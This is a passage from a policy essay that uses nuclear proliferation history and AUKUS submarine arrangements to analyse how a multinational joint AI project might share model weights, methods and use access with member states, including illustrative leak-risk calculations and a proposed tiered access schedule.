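His evidence on timing is more persuasive. Between 1954 and 2009, 17 countries pursued nuclear weapons, and only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had started building a power reactor first. Of those five, only Argentina already had one operating, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb. In another five countries, including France and South Africa, the weapons program came before the power reactors. Someone who knew only that these countries had both could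 easily take the reactors for a cause of the weapons programs when they were an effect.

Miller also compared the chance of starting a weapons program in any given year. From 1954 to 2000, it was 0.51 percent for countries with a power reactor running or under construction and 0.20 percent for the rest. This seemingly large difference is based on few new programs, about 4 in 780 country-years and 11 in 5,418, where a country-year is one country observed for one year.

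Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialized, so Miller estimated nine statistical models, using three definitions of an energy program and different sets of controls. None of the nine estimates was statistically significant, and seven were negative. With the broadest definition and controls for wealth and industry, countries with energy programs had 1.4 times the odds of seeking a bomb. If a country without a program has a 0.20 percent chance of seeking a bomb each year, this would raise the chance to 0.28 percent. Over 30 years, the total chance would rise from 5.8 percent to 8.1 percent.

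Among countries that sought a bomb, having a nuclear energy program made little difference to success. Four of the nine with a program succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. But counting North Korea, where a consortium briefly began building power reactors, as having had a program changes the figures to five of ten with a program and two of seven without one.

Miller admits that an effect would be hard to detect because such events are so rare. His results are good evidence against a very large effect but much weaker evidence that there is none. He also deliberately left out research reactors and general training, so he did not test Fuhrmann's claim about them.

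Miller's explanation is political. Intelligence agencies watch energy programs closely, and inspectors visit them. Sanctions would also do more harm to a country with an energy program, because it may depend on imported fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil cooperation may often hold back developing countries' ability to build weapons.

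A government can also benefit from being able to make a bomb, even if it never starts a weapons program. Gilinsky and Sokolski (2018) criticize the nuclear power advocate Michael Shellenberger for presenting this as an advantage of power plants. He claims that most countries that built them had weapons at least partly in mind, and that the plants alone deter enemies. If he is right, Miller's data leave out governments that wanted only the option of making a bomb. This matters for AI because a member that can run or retrain an advanced model already has much of what a national program would give it.

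The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. The "sensitive assistance" that Kroenig studies resembles copy access and know-how access. A power reactor that needs foreign fuel is closer to use access, because the supplier can cut off the fuel. On this reading, know-how about the dangerous step contributed to proliferation, while reactors that their owners could not keep running alone had little detectable effect.

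### Chips and industrial capacity

In Kroenig's model, industrial capacity mattered more than foreign help. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons, compared with eight times for a country that received sensitive assistance. Miller also found a much larger effect for industrial capacity than for reactors.

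For AI, the equivalent of industrial capacity is advanced chips and the power to run them. If these matter as much as industry did for the bomb, the right to buy chips under Forethought's plan could help a national program more than anything the plan withholds would. Chips are easier to get than a uranium enrichment plant because companies sell them for ordinary purposes, but they are physical goods, so an exporter can count them and refuse to ship them.

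A government needs far fewer chips to run a finished model than to train one, so the chip shortage protects much better against the spread of methods than against the spread of weights.

### Copy access

The nuclear cases understate the risk of giving members the weights, probably by a wide margin. China's first nuclear test came six years after Soviet help began. Israel needed about eight years after French help began, even though France built it a reactor and a reprocessing plant and gave it a weapon design. But a government that receives a model's weights can use the model as soon as it has loaded them onto enough chips.

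The years it took to build a bomb gave other governments time to react. American intelligence learned of Israel's nuclear program a few years after it began, and detected North Korea's reactor two years after construction started. Both countries still got the bomb, but foreign pressure stopped or delayed programs elsewhere. A member state that copied an AI model's weights to a secret data center could have a working system before anyone noticed.

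The closest nuclear equivalent to a copy of the model is the bomb-grade uranium that China gave Pakistan, which also spared the recipient the hardest step. Unlike a model, though, the uranium could not be copied. The nuclear cases may overstate the danger, mainly because models go out of date. A bomb built in 1952 would still be a terrible weapon today, but a member's copy of a model gives it no special advantage once developers release open models of similar ability.

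### Know-how access and staff posts

Whether access to the joint project's methods leads to a national program depends on the member's chips. Britain still had to build a plutonium plant after its scientists came home from Los Alamos. A member with large data centers already has the facilities it needs, and could apply a new training technique in its next model. The risk from such a member is therefore greater than the nuclear cases suggest.

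A member without many chips is in a weaker position than postwar Britain, because it may not be able to buy or build what it lacks. It might also learn the methods without the project, through published research, open models and engineers who change jobs. If it would have learned a technique within a year anyway, the project has advanced its program by a year at most. Sharing know-how with such members is probably less risky than the nuclear cases suggest, unless a technique greatly reduces the number of chips they need.

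Rediscovery also happened in nuclear technology. Britain and the United States reached similar weapon designs while American law prevented them from working together, and Miller cites research by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest skills could build simple centrifuges on its own. But this took years of building and testing. AI researchers can try many ideas on small models first, so keeping a method secret may give an AI project a shorter lead.

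Practical experience takes longer to rediscover. According to Kroenig, Iraq failed with several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 before it settled on one. Pakistan had help from Chinese technicians, who stayed until its enrichment plant was fully working. The nuclear cases are probably a fair guide to how much knowledge staff can take home from a joint AI project, but they overstate how long that knowledge stays useful. Penney's team could still use a 1945 bomb design in 1952, while an engineer's experience with a seven-year-old AI model would be much less useful.

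### Use access

Power reactors that run on foreign fuel are a fairly reassuring precedent for use access. Their owners rarely went on to seek a bomb, and the suppliers could threaten to stop deliveries. A joint AI project could cut off a member much faster than a fuel supplier could.

But the precedent understates the risk from distillation, especially for a member that already trains good models. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and the IAEA assumes that a basic bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. No one has a comparable figure for how many of a model's answers a member could safely keep, and copying them leaves nothing missing for an inspector to find.

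A nuclear energy program also attracted attention because few countries had one and it was widely known that it could lead to weapons. A ministry using the joint project's model would look much like any large company using AI, so Miller's argument about detection applies only weakly to AI.

### Hazardous findings

Nuclear history offers little evidence on hazardous findings, apart from the British reports of 1941. That case suggests that a finding can lead a government to start a program if it convinces the government that something is possible. A test result showing what a model of a certain size can do might have the same effect on a member state unsure whether to invest.

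A member could act on some findings faster than the nuclear cases suggest. A government that knew in 1941 that a bomb was feasible still needed years to build one, whereas an intelligence service could exploit a software flaw the day it learned of it, without a national program.

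## How access terms affect willingness to join

West Germany entered Euratom largely for political reasons, Iran paid into Eurodif for uranium, and Turkey wanted fighter aircraft from the F-35 program. One inequality can cover all these motives. A government gains by joining a joint AI project if

U + Y + I + S + K − C − F > O

- **U** is the value of using the project's models.
- **Y** is income, such as a share of profits.
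- **I** is influence over what the project does.
- **S** is security, including closer ties with allies and confidence that the others aren't building something dangerous.
- **K** is know-how.
- **C** is what the member contributes in money, chips and staff.
- **F** is the freedom it gives up, for example by accepting a limit on training runs at home.
- **O** is its outside option.

These values can't be measured precisely, so this example uses invented numbers to show how they interact. Suppose a government values secure use of the model at 10. It sees a 20 percent chance that the host will cut it off, and expects that having to replace a model its ministries depend on would mean a further loss of 10. Use is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The government also values income at 2, influence at 1, security at 3 and know-how at 4, and it counts 7 against the offer for its contributions and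 2 for the freedom it gives up. The offer is worth 6 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 4 − 7 − 2 = 7. The government's outside option is worth 6, so it joins. Without know-how, the offer is worth only 3, and the government refuses.

The project could still persuade this government to join without sharing any know-how. If the risk of a cut-off fell to zero, use would be worth 10 and the offer would again be worth 7. In this example, the government joins as long as it estimates the risk at below 5 percent.

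A member with the know-how to train its own model also loses less if the service stops. Governments that distrust the host will therefore value know-how more, and they are also the least likely to accept a promise instead.

### Pressure on states that stay out

A project can also attract members by making staying out less attractive. Belfield suggests that chip companies could sell their newest chips to the allied partnership first, and eventually to nobody else. A government that stayed out could then build AI only with older chips.

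In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. Like a joint AI project, the coalition would have to attract members. They suggest offering members security, and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but acknowledge that inspections could leak members' sensitive information.

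In a later post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that rich members could pay more of the cost of monitoring. States that stayed out would get no advanced chips, and members would ban AI services developed in those states. Non-members could also face sanctions, and sabotage if they pursued the forbidden research.

The team gives North Korea as an example of how other countries can respond to a state that breaks such a norm. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, so the example shows the limits of pressure at least as well as its uses. A government that joins only because it fears the consequences of staying out has a strong reason to quietly prepare to leave.

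To prevent this, the MIRI agreement requires a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters. In a joint project, such a rule would make it harder for a state to leave with a national program. But states would also give up more freedom by joining, especially those with large data centers, whose membership the project needs most.

### How the risk of a leak grows

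The main argument for sharing less is the risk of leaks. If each of n holders independently has a yearly chance p of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the earlier examples of stolen weights and influenza findings. If p is 2 percent, the risk is about 17 percent with nine members and 45 percent with thirty.

The 2 percent is an illustration, because nobody knows the true figure and it would differ from one government to another. The assumption that leaks are independent is also doubtful. If all members used the same security software, one flaw could expose every copy at once. At one extreme, where either all members leak or none does, the risk stays at 2 percent however many members there are. At the other, where no two members ever leak in the same year, the risks add up to 18 percent for nine members and 60 percent for thirty. With nine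 members and p at 2 percent, the formula's result is therefore already close to the worst case.

The risk depends just as much on how long the secret matters. Over five years, the risk with nine holders rises to about 60 percent. But if open-weight models catch up quickly enough that a model's weights need protection for only six months, the risk is about 9 percent with nine holders and 26 percent with thirty. Some training methods may stay valuable for longer.

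The formula includes only the states that hold the secret, which may not be all the members. Suppose nine of thirty members hold the weights, with a 2 percent risk each. The other 21 can only use the model, with a 0.2 percent risk each of letting someone extract its abilities. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁹ × 0.998²¹, or about 20 percent, compared with 45 percent if all thirty held the weights.

### How withholding can also spread the technology

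This calculation leaves out governments that reject poor access terms and build their own models. Those models can leak too, and national programs may protect them less well than a joint project would.

In an example with invented numbers, the project invites nine states that can each build an advanced model. Offering more access persuades more of them to join, but it also gives each member more to leak. Each state that refuses starts a national program with a 5 percent yearly risk of leaking to someone outside the nine.

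| What members receive | Members | Yearly risk per member | National programs | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only | 6 | 0.5% | 3 | 16.8% |
| Use and a sealed copy | 8 | 1% | 1 | 12.3% |
| Weights and methods | 9 | 3% | None | 24.0% |

The calculation for the middle row is 1 − 0.99⁸ × 0.95. Total risk is lowest there because offering a sealed copy brings in two more states and adds only a little risk per member. The example counts only leaks beyond the nine states. Use-only access looks even worse if an ally's national program also counts as proliferation.

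The result depends mainly on the assumption that states that refuse to join can and will build alone. If they lack the chips, the risk falls to 3.0 percent with use-only access and 7.7 percent with sealed copies, so the project should offer as little access as possible. Use-only access is also safest if they do build but each national program has a risk below about 2.5 percent. Full access is safest if strict security can keep each member's risk below about 1.5 percent.

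After a refusal, a government may wait for permission rather than build alone. South Korea wanted nuclear-powered submarines for about 20 years while the United States withheld its approval because of proliferation concerns, according to *The U.S. ally getting nuclear submarines with no AUKUS deal* (Dingwall, 2026). President Trump agreed in October 2025, and South Korea now plans to build them by the mid-2030s. Its wait suggests that an ally with a great deal to lose may accept a refusal for a long time without giving up the idea.

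### What members could get instead of know-how

Use of the model, shares, chips and votes could each make up for some of the know-how that a member doesn't receive. They differ greatly in how well they protect a member that loses access to the model.

Guaranteed use meets the ordinary needs of most governments, but when it ends they keep only the answers they have already received. The American order of June 2026 showed how quickly access can end. Iran's dispute with Eurodif shows that even owning part of the supplier doesn't secure delivery.

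Shares may be more secure than a promise of service. Bostrom argues that property rights are older and better established than any new rule for governing AI, and that wide ownership would give powerful people in the host country a personal interest in defending those rights. A government that confiscated the shares would harm its own investors too, whereas one that cut off foreign ministries' access to the model might not. But dividends don't replace access to a model, and they may shrink just when the member needs them, because a company that can't sell abroad loses revenue.

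Chips protect a member much better because they are already on its soil. If it lost the project's service, it could load an open-weight model onto them the same day. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that chips wear out and become obsolete, so this protection fades. Another drawback, as in Forethought's plan, is that the chips also help a national program.

Votes help members only with decisions that they make together. The voting and key-splitting rules of an Intelsat for AGI could stop the release of a model's weights, but they couldn't keep a service running if the host government ordered the data centers to shut the service down. The allies in Belfield's partnership would have no votes, and threatening to leave gives a member influence only if it supplies something the project can't easily replace.

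### Sealed reactors for Australia

Under a black-box arrangement, the recipient at least keeps what it receives. AUKUS, a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, is testing a version of this with nuclear submarines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026), the United States is to sell Australia three to five Virginia-class submarines. Australia would then build additional submarines to a new British-Australian design, with help from both partners, to reach a fleet of eight. Australia has committed A$368 billion over three decades.

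Under the UK Government's *Agreement for cooperation related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2024), Britain or the United States would sell Australia the nuclear fuel for its submarine reactors inside complete, welded power units. Australia may not use any other fuel in its submarines unless the partners agree, and may not enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess spent fuel for the submarines. If Australia seriously breaks its non-proliferation obligations or explodes a nuclear device, the suppliers can demand the return of everything they supplied.

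The UK Government's *Fact sheet trilateral Australia UK US partnership on nuclear powered submarines* says that the submarines' power units should never need refueling. Making a weapon from the fuel would require chemical processing, and Australia has no facilities for that.

Australia's partners may share information with it about how to design, manufacture, run and maintain the reactors, but nothing important to building or running enrichment or reprocessing plants. Australia could therefore learn a lot about the reactors without learning how to make material for a bomb. Drawing such a line would be much harder in AI, because the same weights make a model both useful and dangerous.

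Once Australia has a submarine reactor, it is well protected against a cut-off by its suppliers. According to DTR's *AUKUS Round Up* (2026), the first Australian-built submarine should run until the early 2070s without new fuel. The suppliers would keep some leverage through spare parts and technical help, but they couldn't stop the submarine immediately, the way a host could stop an AI service.

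Until delivery, Australia's position is much weaker. The agreement permits the suppliers to transfer reactors but doesn't oblige them to. Any of the three countries can end it with a year's notice, and they must settle disputes by consultation, without a court or arbitrator. American law lets the president transfer a submarine only if this doesn't weaken the US Navy's submarine force, and the United States can decline without penalty, according to *US warned of fleet reduction due to submarine sales to Australia*, a UA.News summary of a Guardian report.

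American yards are also building too few submarines. According to the Congressional Research Service, they have built 1.1 to 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year since 2022. They need to build 2.33 a year to meet the navy's needs, replace the boats sold to Australia and reduce the backlog. The Vanguard USA's *Marles Says CBO Is Wrong About AUKUS Submarine Sales* (2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, the US Congressional Budget Office warned that the sales would leave the navy with fewer attack submarines for many years.

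Australia's defense minister, Richard Marles, rejected the warning and said that American production was increasing (The Straits Times' *Australia criticises US Congressional Budget Office over AUKUS comments*). In October he had said that the first submarine was on track for around 2030 (The Straits Times' *AUKUS on track for Australia nuclear-powered subs in early 2030s*), though other reports give 2032.

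The plan has already changed once, in May 2026, when the two governments announced that all three submarines in the planned sale would come from the US Navy's existing fleet instead of a mix of old and new, according to Xinhua's *美国会报告：对澳出售核潜艇有损美自身力量* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also reports that an independent Australian inquiry called on November 4 for an immediate end to the submarine cooperation. China opposes AUKUS and has an interest in publicizing such criticism. But Australia's risk of paying without receiving the submarines does not depend on Xinhua's reporting, because it comes from American law.

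Work on the reactors for the Australian-built submarines has begun in Britain. Naval News' *Australia announces acquisition of long-lead items for AUKUS nuclear propulsion systems* reports that Australia is paying A$310 million for parts that take a long time to make, including parts for the first two reactors. In late November 2026 Australia still had no nuclear submarine or submarine reactor of its own.

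The Congressional Research Service also describes an alternative in which the United States would build up to eight additional submarines for its own navy and operate them from Australia. Australia would then have something closer to use access. The United States has a reason to prefer this, since Marles said in 2023 that Australia would not promise to use its submarines in an American war with China. Delivering a product reassures the recipient because the supplier can no longer control it, but that loss of control may also make the supplier hesitate to deliver.

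Australia accepted these terms because it wanted submarines it could not easily build alone. A country might not have agreed to them if it had its own reactor industry or suspected it would never receive the submarines.

### What could make a promise of supply credible

A host will usually keep its promise if it stands to lose more than it would gain by breaking it. It might have to pay compensation, and it might lose members' future payments and the inputs they provide. In an emergency, however, a host may think its own security is at stake, and then hardly any fine would be large enough to deter it. A credible promise therefore needs arrangements that work even when the host wants to break it.

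The project could run the service from data centers in at least two countries, each with enough spare capacity to serve all the members, so that no single host could stop it. The project would have another site to protect, and the hosts might still act together, but two governments are less likely to impose a ban at the same time than one is to impose it alone.

Members could also hold a fallback copy of an older model on their own premises, sealed if the hardware for that exists. A member that lost the service could keep its ministries running while it looked for a replacement. If the copy leaked, the damage would be limited, because open models would soon be just as good. The copy would need to be recent enough to outperform models anyone can download, but a very new one would carry almost the full risk of sharing the latest weights.

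Mutual dependence helps too, as Britain's share of the uranium supply did after the Second World War. The Netherlands might make its supply of chip-making machines conditional on uninterrupted access to the project's results. Most members have nothing comparable to withhold, so they would depend more on formal guarantees.

Those guarantees should include an export license that the host grants in advance for the whole period of membership. The treaty could still allow a short suspension in an emergency, but a panel that the host doesn't control would have to approve any extension. Members could pay part of their contributions into a neutral account that releases the money only while the service runs. This wouldn't stop a determined host from cutting off access, but it would prevent the host from collecting that money for a service it no longer provides.

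The project needs enough capacity to give members the access it promised. Australia is investing billions of dollars in American and British submarine production, partly because the United States can hardly sell submarines that it urgently needs itself. A member of an AI project should likewise ask for a fixed share of computing power that applies even when the host wants more for its own use.

### A possible access schedule

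A joint AI project could combine these substitutes with limited access to its secrets. The following schedule is one way to do it.

| Result | Who receives it | Main conditions | Cost in security | Cost in membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the newest model | Every member | Reserved capacity, service from two or more countries | Distillation, more sites to protect | Low if members trust the guarantee |
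| Newest weights | The project's own sites | One security standard, joint control of copying | A few well-guarded targets | May deter states that want independent military use |
| Older weights | Members that pass an inspection | Sealed hardware if possible, no transfer to others | Moderate, and falling as open models improve | Low, since a fallback makes joining safer |
| Methods | Project staff who need them; safety methods go to all members | Vetting by the project, limits on use at home | Staff take knowledge home | High for states with strong AI companies |
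| Hazardous findings | Warnings go to all; details to those who must act | Deadlines, records of access, a right of appeal | A recipient may exploit the details | High if one state decides who needs them |

Distillation remains a risk under the terms in the first row, and close monitoring would make the service less attractive to ministries with secrets of their own. The project could at least limit access without safeguards to a small number of testers.

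The conditions for holding weights need to be the same for everyone. Belfield uses a scale of five security levels from the research organization RAND. In 2024 he judged that no AI company had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Only the top two levels are meant to protect weights against determined states. If the project required the fifth level for its newest weights, perhaps no member's site would qualify at first.

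Under AUKUS, every computer system that handles classified reactor information must meet the requirements of the American naval reactor program. This common standard avoids Urenco's reliance on each government's own procedures. But in a joint AI project, the host could use a standard it controlled as an excuse to exclude a member, so inspectors from several countries would have to apply it.

Methods are the hardest part of the schedule to settle, because the states best able to use them also have the most to contribute. Under the AUKUS agreement, if Australians invent something that draws on the reactor technology they received, Australia must transfer ownership to the country that supplied it, but keeps a free license for government purposes. A similar rule would discourage AI companies from bringing their best ideas to the project. The project could instead let inventors keep ownership,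 take a license to use their inventions in joint work, and restrict the use of its own methods elsewhere.

For hazardous findings, members would need to agree in advance on who has to act and therefore gets the details first. For a software flaw, that could be the software's maker and the security agencies of countries that use it. Every other member would receive a warning, then the details once a repair was available or a fixed deadline had passed. A capability that nobody can defend against needs a much longer delay, which a panel would have to review regularly so that secrecy didn't become permanent by default.

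### Equal access or tiers

The case for equal access is stronger than the risk of leaks alone suggests, because members that see the same results can check one another's claims, and no member can use secret knowledge from the project against the rest. Secrecy can also create false fears. Belfield mentions that during the Cold War, secrecy helped turn American worries about falling behind in bombers and missiles, and Soviet worries about biological weapons, into pressure for an arms race. A member that can't see what its partners receive may likewise overestimate their advantage and start a national program.

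Equal access to everything makes proliferation more likely as membership grows, and many members wouldn't gain much from it. A country without large data centers has little use for the newest model weights and may settle for the product alone, as most F-35 partners did. Tiered access lets such countries pay less and take on fewer security obligations, and it limits the number of places from which the project's secrets could leak.

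The schedule above gives all members the same right to use the model, receive warnings and qualify for more access, but it is unequal in practice because some could meet the security standard much sooner than others. A government is more likely to accept a lower tier if it knows how to move to a higher one.

The states most likely to build AI alone would do the most damage by refusing to join, which is a reason to offer them more access. But doing so would reward having a national program, as the United States did when it resumed sharing nuclear information with Britain in 1958. Fixed criteria, agreed before anyone joins, would weaken the incentive to have such a program, as long as the strongest member doesn't make private exceptions like those Israel got for the F-35.
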